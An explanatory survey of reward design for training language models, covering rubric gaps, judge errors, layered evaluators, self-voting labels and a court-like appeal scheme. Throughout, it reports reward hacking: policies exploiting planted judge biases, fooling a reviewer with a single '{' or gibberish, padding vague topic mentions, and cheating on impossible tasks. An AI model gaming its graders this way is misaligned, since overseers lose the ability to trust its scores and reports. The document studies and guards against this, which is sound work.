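The harm from an incomplete rubric probably depends on what is missing. If a rubric loses a random half of its criteria, the rest may still represent the whole. Mahmoud and colleagues studied rubrics that mostly left out criteria about faults. During training with their stronger judge, the share of criteria satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent for those that require content, but fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent for those about accuracy or unwanted content.

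The stronger judge reduced the problem but did not remove it. On science questions, overall quality fell by 1.65 points on a seven-point scale with the weaker judge and by 0.31 with the stronger one. Even with the stronger judge, judges without the rubric rated the trained model better than the original in only 37.6 per cent of comparisons.

An outside benchmark can miss this kind of failure. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested their medical models on HealthBench. The model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge improved until the end, so the benchmark did expose the weaker judge's mistakes. It was less suited to exposing missing criteria, because 76 per cent of its weight is also on criteria that reward including something.

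Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for errors, irrelevance and excessive length, but they did not test this. They cite earlier work in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge, and the researchers proposed adding criteria against such tricks. Other researchers compare pairs of responses during training to find new criteria, so the rubric can cover behaviour that its original writers did not expect.

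### New criteria bring new errors

Every new criterion is also something a judge can misread. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weaker judge wrongly credited 10.3 per cent of all criteria in medicine and wrongly rejected 6.8 per cent. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8 per cent and wrongly rejected 4.4 per cent. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 18 judges on disputed criteria. On the harder half, the judges' balanced accuracy ranged from 56 to 85 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

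A longer list of criteria gives a policy more chances to find an error, but each error is worth less. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues classified had about 26 criteria per question. If each criterion independently had a 5 per cent chance of containing an exploitable error, 74 per cent of such rubrics would contain at least one. With equal weights, though, exploiting one criterion would earn less than 4 per cent of the full reward, so a trick that works on many criteria at once is the greater danger.

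Mahmoud and colleagues found signs of such tricks when they used a language model to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause:

- In 36.0 per cent of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them.
- In 34.6 per cent, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or did not fully state.
- In 29.4 per cent, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the exact claim.

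The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. A policy that learns to mention many relevant topics vaguely could therefore raise its scores from both judges.

Some of these errors are easier to prevent when each criterion covers only one requirement. Suppose an answer should state a dose and warn about overdose. With a separate criterion for each, the judge is less likely to overlook the warning, but an answer that states the dose without the warning gets half the credit. If the dose is dangerous without the warning, that half credit is a new false positive. A program can avoid this by awarding points only when the judge has separately confirmed both parts.

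Criteria that deduct points can create false negatives. For example, a length penalty may lower the score of a long answer to a question that needs one, so it has to measure padding, not just word count.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

where the bias covers things like a preference for long or flattering answers. In this model, reward hacking is growth in the average bias during training. Gupta and Joshi report that when the researchers planted eight biases in judges, policies exploited six of them, after between 68 and 478 training steps. They took longer to exploit biases that had less to do with the task.

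Researchers can check whether a policy is learning to exploit its training judge by comparing that judge's scores with a second judge's. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from a different model family regrades the policy's responses every 20 training steps. If one judge is stricter by a fixed amount, the gap between their scores stays constant, so a widening gap suggests that the policy is learning to exploit the training judge. But because both judges use the same rubric, this comparison can't detect a criterion that the rubric omits.

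Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge: how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble those it writes when given the rubric. In all four of their runs, this resemblance peaked within 100 steps of the point at which a panel of stronger models gave its highest scores. The signal can help show when to stop training with a weak judge, but it also depends on the rubric.

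### Trading one criterion against another

When a reward has several criteria, designers have to decide how to handle conflicts between them. A rubric that uses a weighted sum trades the criteria off at a fixed rate. If safety and helpfulness have equal weights, one extra point of helpfulness makes up for one lost point of safety, however dangerous the answer already is.

A weighted sum can also rule out a compromise completely. Suppose separate evaluators score three possible answers to a risky question:

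| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 10 | 0 |
| Careful partial answer | 4 | 5 |
| Refusal | 0 | 10 |

With equal weights, the full instructions and the refusal each score 5 and the careful answer scores 4.5. Putting more weight on helpfulness favours the full instructions, and putting more on safety favours the refusal, so no choice of weights makes the careful answer best.

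Under a hard constraint that every answer must score at least 5 for safety, a policy that maximises helpfulness chooses the careful answer. The constraint has to apply to each answer. If safety only has to average 5, the policy can give full instructions half the time and refuse the other half, which averages 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4 for the careful answer. A common way to enforce such an average is to increase the weight on safety whenever the average falls too low. This produces a weighted sum with a changing weight, so it still favours full instructions or refusals over the careful answer.

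With a constraint, differences between answers on the same side of the limit don't affect the reward. If both pass, an answer with a safety score of 9 gets no more credit than one with a score of 5. If answers below the limit earn nothing and every answer in a group falls below it, the rewards are all equal and GRPO gets no learning signal. Training can also keep the policy just above the limit, where a small scoring error can let an unsafe answer through. If the evaluator wrongly marks a good answer as unsafe, that answer loses all its reward, whereas in a weighted sum it would lose only some.

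An employer can direct effort towards a task by rewarding it or by restricting the activities that compete with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that restrictions are most useful when good work is hard to measure. In their model, a salesperson paid mainly by commission can have more freedom to do personal business at work than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, because the commission already motivates the salesperson to focus on the job. To enforce a ban, an employer only has to detect the forbidden activity, not decide how much good work would make up for it.

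### Treating a reward as evidence

Weighted sums and constraints both take the written criteria as the designers' final word. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. They assume that designers try out rewards in the situations they have in mind and tend to choose ones that work well there:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

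A larger β means the designer is better at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule, which updates probabilities on new evidence, then gives a probability for each possible true reward. If two possible true rewards would lead to the same behaviour in training, the written reward can't show which one the designer meant.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that crosses a map to reach a target, preferring dirt to grass. The training map contains no lava, so the designer doesn't think to penalise it, but lava covers 5 per cent of the test map. A robot that follows the written reward literally may drive through the lava. The paper's method instead leaves the value of lava uncertain, because any value would have produced the same behaviour in training.

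Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose a short cut across unknown ground saves 3 points, and crossing that ground is equally likely to add −10, 0 or +10. On average the short cut is worth +3, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes it. In the worst case it is worth −7, so a cautious robot goes round. The researchers therefore had the robot choose routes by their worst plausible reward, and it largely avoided lava in the simpler tests.

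The method also helps when two measures agree in training but disagree later. In another test, two sensors identified every kind of terrain correctly on the training map. On the test map, one sensor classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

However, the robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an unexpected pot of gold, and they suggest having the robot ask the designer. Their method also needs the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the possibilities it considers. It worked less well when a program first sorted each patch of ground into the known types. The method then had to find a reward that matched behaviour planned from the sorted types and also work out how uncertain that reward was.

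*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) extends the idea to two rewards that conflict. In one example, an assistant books a flight for Alice, who has said she wants the shortest one but has usually chosen cheaper ones. The options are $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. Adding the two inferred rewards weights a dollar and an hour equally, so the assistant would book the $2 flight without asking. The researchers would rather have it treat all four flights as possible choices and ask Alice.

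The standard way to combine evidence is to multiply the probabilities that each source gives to a possible reward. This works badly when one source is confidently wrong, because every possible reward then gets a very low probability from at least one source. Multitask Inverse Reward Design instead takes a reward from each of two sources and simulates an agent that sometimes follows one and sometimes the other. It then looks for single rewards that would explain the mixed behaviour.

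Acting on any reward the method finds is provably no worse, by the true reward, than acting on the worse of the two original rewards. The proof assumes that the agent plans in the same approximately optimal way as the simulated agent. The guarantee doesn't help if both original rewards are wrong.

A cooking simulation shows the method's trade-off. The agent has flour, which it can make into pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. One reward gives 3 points for cake and the other gives 3 for toast, while both give 1 for pasta. The simulated behaviour includes only cake and toast, so the agent makes dough, which keeps both options open. But each reward might be wrong about the food it scores highest, and pasta could be best. Under methods that allow for this, the agent leaves the flour alone. Considering more possible errors protects more options but gives the agent less reason to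 do anything useful.

The experiments used only this small simulated kitchen, with rewards that are weighted sums of a few known features. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say the method could require too much computation in realistic settings, because it must solve a separate learning problem for each possible reward it considers.

Combining sources that leave different things uncertain can reduce the need for caution. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) compares sources by which possible rewards each one fails to distinguish. It proves that if each of two sources rules out some possibilities that the other doesn't, the two together leave less uncertainty than either does alone. Most kinds of data about the same environment seem to leave similar uncertainty, so the paper suggests collecting data from several environments. In the robot example,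 a second training map with lava on it would show how the designer values lava, but only if someone thinks to include it.

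## Arranging evaluators in layers

Using several evaluators on every response is expensive and often unnecessary. In mathematics, for example, rule-based checkers need almost no compute, and nearly every answer they accept is right, so only the answers they reject need a second check. Designers can therefore arrange evaluators in sequence, where each later one checks only the responses that an earlier one passed, or only those it rejected, and the slowest and most reliable evaluators check very few.

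A full sequence might look like this:

| Layer | What it sees | Error it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap check, such as a rule | Every response | Plainly wrong answers that would earn reward |
| Second look | What the cheap check rejected | False negatives |
| Stricter look | Doubtful passes, such as answers the second look restored | False positives |
| Random audit | A small random sample of all verdicts | Errors that the earlier layers share |
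| Person | Cases the audit cannot settle | Wrong or incomplete criteria |

Most of the experiments so far have used only a cheap check and a second look.

### A worked case

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers and 300 of them are correct. Three evaluators with independent errors check them in turn:

- A rule rejects 14 per cent of correct answers and accepts 1 per cent of wrong ones. It misses 42 correct answers and passes 7 wrong ones.
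- A language model, here called the reviewer, rechecks all 735 rejections. It recognises five correct answers in six and accepts one wrong answer in ten, so it restores 35 correct answers but also admits 69 wrong ones.
- A stricter model checks those 104 answers. It keeps 95 per cent of the correct ones and 10 per cent of the wrong ones, which leaves about 33 and 7.

In the next table, J is again Youden's index, 1 − ρ+ − ρ−.

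| Evaluators used | Model checks | Correct answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded | Wrong share of rewards | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0 | 258 | 7 | 2.6% | 0.85 |
| Rule and reviewer | 735 | 293 | 76 | 20.6% | 0.87 |
| Rule, reviewer and stricter model | 839 | 291 | 14 | 4.6% | 0.95 |

Adding only the reviewer hardly raises J, because it corrects most of the false negatives but makes false positives about eleven times as common. By Rad and colleagues' equation, the policy would learn about 7 per cent more slowly with the reviewer than with the rule alone. If the stricter model were added as well, the policy would learn about 7 per cent faster than with the rule alone.

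Running all three evaluators on every answer would give the same final verdicts but take 2,000 model checks instead of 839. The stricter model also does much better in sequence than alone. If it judged all 1,000 answers by itself, it would reward 285 correct ones and 70 wrong ones.

The stricter model should not recheck the 265 answers that the rule accepted, because a strict check is worth running only where wrong answers are common. Just 7 of these answers are wrong, so the stricter model would remove about 6 wrong answers and 13 correct ones.

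An audit measures errors instead of removing them. After all three checks, 14 of the 305 rewarded answers are wrong, and an audit of 15 rewarded answers has only an even chance of finding one. But if the policy learns a trick that spreads to a fifth of the rewarded answers, the same audit finds an example about 97 per cent of the time. Small audits are therefore much better at finding the exploitable errors that do most damage than at finding scattered mistakes. A person can then decide whether the trick counts as cheating, which the written criteria may leave unclear.

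### Why the share of wrong answers matters

The reviewer accepts only a tenth of the wrong answers it sees, yet two thirds of the answers it restores are wrong, because wrong answers make up 94 per cent of what it sees. The effect of a check is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the number of correct answers for each wrong one:

odds among accepted answers = odds among answers checked × (1 − ρ−)/ρ+

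Here ρ− and ρ+ are the error rates of that check. The rule's rejections contain 42 correct answers and 693 wrong ones, so the odds that a rejected answer is correct are 0.06. Acceptance by the reviewer multiplies these odds by 0.83/0.1, or 8.3, which gives about one correct answer for every two wrong ones. Acceptance by the stricter model then multiplies the new odds by 9.5, which gives nearly five correct answers for each wrong one.

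With the same three evaluators, the results depend heavily on how good the policy is:

| Correct answers in 1,000 | Wrong share of what the reviewer restores | Wrong share after the stricter model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 81% |
| 300 | 66% | 17% |
| 900 | 9% | 1% |

False negatives do the most harm on hard problems, but those are also the problems where rechecking rejected answers lets through the most wrong answers for each correct one it restores.

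The share of rejected responses that are correct varies widely between real collections. Xu and colleagues found that it was 38.5 per cent, and at that share only 16 per cent of the answers the imaginary reviewer restored would be wrong. Huang and colleagues tested reviewers on rejections from the DeepscaleR collection, where random guessing had a precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) of 7 per cent, which implies that only about 7 per cent of the rejections were correct. The reviewer they chose reached a precision of 70 per cent and recognised half of the correct answers. Out of 1,000 rejections, it would restore about 35 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, so it accepted fewer than 2 per cent of the wrong answers.

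Layered evaluators catch fewer wrong answers when their errors are correlated. If the stricter model accepts half of the wrong answers that fooled the reviewer, instead of a tenth, about 35 wrong answers earn reward instead of 7. A designer who uses two similar language models for these layers should expect an increase like this.

### Training with a second look

Xu and colleagues' TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that rechecks only answers that a rule rejects. The much larger models they used to audit rejections could do the same job, but running them throughout training would take too much computation. Gupta and Joshi put TinyV's benefit at 2.6 to 2.8 points, with each training step taking 6 per cent longer. They also note that nobody has reported its false positive rate.

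Repairing the answer key once, before training, would probably not be enough. Xu and colleagues found that by the end of training, the rule had wrongly rejected at least one response on 46.7 per cent of problems for one model and 50.5 per cent for another. This is probably because the models kept writing their answers in new ways.

Huang and colleagues added a reviewer to the Hugging Face checker as a second check. This raised the average score by 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7 per cent, probably in part because the reviewer writes out its reasoning before each verdict.

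They then tried to improve the reviewer by training it on examples of verification. In tests on fixed answers, its average precision rose from 68 to 73 per cent, and the share of correct answers it recognised rose from 49 to 62 per cent. But it failed when they used it to train the policy. After about 450 iterations, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's verdicts on the same kind of responses became much less favourable. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{", or with long stretches of gibberish. Its best score was only 0.6 points higher than with the rule alone.

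The rule correctly rejected "{" every time, but a rejection only sent the response to the reviewer, whose approval was final. An arrangement like this accepts a response if either evaluator does, so the policy only needs to fool the weaker one.

In direct tests, meaningless symbols fooled the untrained reviewer 23.6 per cent of the time, nearly as often as the trained version (29.5 per cent). Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover this weakness, so a stronger policy might exploit it. A verifier called xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted such symbols only 0.2 per cent of the time. When they trained a policy with it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts throughout. A verifier like this might work well as a stricter check on restored answers, although they did not test that arrangement.

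Designers can also limit how often the weaker evaluator affects the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used a model to grade reasoning steps only when every response in a group had failed. This avoided the reward hacking that occurred when the same model supplied the whole reward.

### Measuring the rule's mistakes

A second look can also show how often the rule is wrong. Cai and colleagues send a random tenth of the rule's rejections to TinyV, a step they call an appeal. If TinyV overturns n of them, the rule has probably rejected about 10n correct responses in all, so

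estimated ρ− = 10n / (10n + number of responses the rule accepted)

The formula assumes that everything the rule accepted was right and that TinyV makes no mistakes. In the worked case, a perfect reviewer would overturn about 4.2 of 73.5 sampled rejections, giving an estimate of 13.7 per cent, close to the true 14. The imperfect reviewer would overturn 10.4, most of them wrongly, giving an estimate of 28 per cent.

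Cai and colleagues smooth the estimate over time and use it to weight the training updates. An accepted response gets a weight of ρ−, and a rejected one gets ρ− − 1. With ρ− = 0.14 and ρ+ = 0.01, these are +0.14 and −0.86, and the average weights are

correct response: 0.86 × 0.14 − 0.14 × 0.86 = 0

wrong response: 0.01 × 0.14 − 0.99 × 0.86 = −0.85

On average, training directly lowers the probability of wrong responses but does not directly change the probability of correct ones. Probabilities must add up to one, so the correct responses gain what the wrong ones lose.

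The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. "Appeals" means that successful appeals earn reward, without the correction.

| Model | Rule | Language-model judge | Rule with appeals | Appeals and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
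| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Appeals alone did worse than the plain rule for three of the four models. A reviewer that accepts too many wrong answers could cause this, as in the worked case. When Cai and colleagues compared evaluators on 500 problems, the rule wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none, while a language-model verifier wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168.

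Adding the correction raised scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule alone, with little extra computation. For the smallest Qwen model, about 9 per cent of responses went to TinyV, which overturned 27 per cent of the rejections it checked. With eight attempts per problem, the advantage was less consistent, and two of the four models did slightly worse than with the rule alone.

The estimated error rate may not have produced these gains. The two weights always differ by 1, so a different ρ− adds the same constant to both. Cai and colleagues note that such a constant doesn't change the expected update in the simplest form of training. It can matter in practice because of small samples and the limits on each update, but the results hardly changed when they supplied rates between 0.1 and 0.3 instead of the true 0.2. The corrected version also skips GRPO's usual rescaling within each group,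 which may explain part of the improvement.

### Outside checks on a model's own votes

When training has no answer key, the policy can answer each problem many times, with the most common answer serving as the key. This can work surprisingly well at first. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which only 37 per cent of the most common answers were right at the start, but 92 per cent of the rewards were right. Suppose three of 16 responses agree on a wrong answer and the other 13 give various other wrong answers. The three are wrongly rewarded, but the other 13 are correctly marked wrong, so 13 of the 16 rewards are right.

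*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training can reinforce a popular wrong answer as responses converge on it. The wrong answer becomes the label, so responses that match it earn reward and correct responses earn nothing. The next round then contains more responses with the wrong answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows where this can end. After a small model was trained on competition problems, its answers to each problem agreed almost completely, but its accuracy had fallen to zero.

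One response is to add a layer in which the policy checks its own work. In *CoVerRL* (2026), a majority vote produces a provisional label, and the same model then checks a limited number of the solutions that support it. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), problems with a weak majority go to a verification stage that considers several candidate answers. If none passes, training skips the problem. Skipping is sensible when the alternative is a guess, but problems with strong agreement can also need checking, because agreement was nearly complete in the run that ended at zero accuracy.

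A model that checks itself may also repeat its own misconceptions. Gupta and Joshi conclude that methods without any outside signal can delay collapse but cannot correct a consensus that is systematically wrong. Even a little outside information does much better:

- One study required a Lean proof of the majority answer before using it as a label. For one model, the average score on nine benchmarks was 35.40, compared with 35.56 when training used the true answers. The proof check was far from perfect, with a precision of 84.5 per cent.
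- Another bought true labels for 20 per cent of the problems. This prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose at random.
- A third gave extra votes to responses that a software tool had verified. This beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, although the tool's precision was only 25 to 39 per cent. Discarding the responses that failed the tool's check made results worse.

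The tool's low precision probably explains why extra votes and discarding gave different results. An unreliable check can help decide a close vote, but it does harm if it can overrule a clear one.

In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a strategy called Oracle substantially reduced collapse by using the true answers to decide which labels would help most. A designer who needs to buy labels doesn't have those answers, so Oracle shows how much well-chosen labels can achieve but isn't a practical method. Practical methods have to approximate its choices from signs such as the model's uncertainty.

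### A proposal modelled on courts

A speculative proposal from 2026 combines nearly all of these layers into something like a legal system. It includes no experiments.

The first part of the proposal lets a policy stop and appeal when it faces an impossible task or a verifier that rejects correct work. Without an appeal, the policy could earn reward in these cases only by cheating. The appeal would have to include evidence that someone can check, such as proof that a file is missing, or one precise question whose answer would settle the matter. A judge with little computing time would decide the clear cases and pass the rest to judges with more, and finally to a person.

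To discourage false appeals, the policy would also state the probability p that its appeal will succeed, and pay a penalty known as the Brier score:

penalty = (p − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose an appeal has a 30 per cent chance of success. Stating 30 per cent gives an average penalty of 0.21, while stating 90 per cent gives 0.57, so the policy minimises its average penalty by stating the chance it expects. It could still avoid every penalty by never appealing. The proposal therefore includes some tasks known to be impossible, and forces an appeal at random moments to check whether the policy should have made one.

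After the policy finishes the task, the main verifier judges the work and looks for cheating, using an archive of tricks from earlier policies. It can also write new tests. Meanwhile, the policy reports any cheating of its own, with evidence, and estimates how likely the verifier is to have found it. These estimates help designers see what the verifier may miss. The reward for this self-report must not affect how the policy learns to do the task. Otherwise, the policy might cheat in an obvious way just to be rewarded for admitting it.

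A second-level verifier then compares the reports:

| Verifier's report | Policy's self-report | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| No cheating | No cheating | The work earns its reward, but a few random cases get an expensive audit |
| Cheating | No cheating | If the charge holds up, the self-report loses reward and the trick enters the archive |
| No cheating | Cheating | If the admission holds up, the self-report gains reward, the verifier loses some, and the trick enters the archive |
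| Cheating | Cheating | If the reports match, both gain reward and the policy loses reward for the task |

The random audits would not deter cheating by themselves. Suppose honest work succeeds one time in ten, undetected cheating always earns 1 point, and audits cover 2 per cent of cases. The penalty for cheating would have to be more than 44 points for honest work to earn more on average. GRPO could not apply such a penalty in full, because it rescales rewards so that the advantage of any response in a group of 16 stays between about −3.9 and +3.9. Audits are more useful for discovering tricks, which the archive then helps the verifier catch every time.

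A few results bear on individual parts of a layered arrangement. Gupta and Joshi report that a "judge-blind" auditing agent flagged all six training runs in which policies had exploited biases planted in a judge. They also report that when language models wrote new tests to repair weak test suites, 61.9 per cent of the tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. A verifier that writes its own tests could therefore replace false positives with false negatives, which is one reason to let the policy appeal a rejection.

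The proposal's author concedes that the design treats the second-level verifier as correct, although it is fallible like every other part. It can have more computing time and evidence than the main verifier, but someone would still have to check it. Scored confidence doesn't solve this, because the scores train each part to predict the final ruling, which may be wrong. If the second-level verifier always overlooks a certain trick, a policy can use the trick, confidently deny using it, and still be well calibrated.

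### Grading how a task was done

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) describes plans for a simpler version of the same idea. OpenAI would make wider use of graders that assess how a model did a task as well as whether it finished. These graders reward a model for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

This addresses both kinds of error. If a grader checks only for completion, an honest report that the task is impossible gets no reward, which is a false negative, and a faked solution can get full reward, which is a false positive. But rewarding safe stops may teach a policy to call hard tasks impossible, so the grader has to distinguish hard tasks from impossible ones. OpenAI has not said how often its graders succeed at this.

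### Whether layers are just a larger reward function

Training still uses one score for each response, however many layers there are. One could object that the layers are therefore a single, larger reward function, with its own errors for the policy to exploit.

Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies to the combined reward from a fixed set of layers as it does to any other reward, so some policy will almost certainly score higher while doing worse. The risk is greatest when a single lenient layer can approve a response alone, as in Huang and colleagues' experiment, or when the layers share a blind spot. Averaging more evaluators of the same kind has the same limit.

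Layers can still make the evaluators' errors much harder for the policy to find. As with any rule that requires two evaluators to approve, few responses fool both the reviewer and the stricter model by chance, so training mostly reinforces correct work until the policy finds one that does. This advantage shrinks if the policy can reason about its evaluators and deliberately search for tricks.

Some layers also do things that a larger fixed function cannot. An answer key or a person adds information about what the designers want. A layer can cancel an update when nobody knows the right verdict, and appeals let the policy earn reward honestly on a broken task. Audits let designers change the reward during training, so a trick that once earned reward may stop working.

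Such repairs help but do not last indefinitely. Gupta and Joshi describe how researchers retrained a judge to resist the meaningless words and symbols that had fooled it. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judges on two sets of problems. When the researchers searched again, they found new words and symbols that fooled the repaired judges between 8.75 and 31 per cent of the time.
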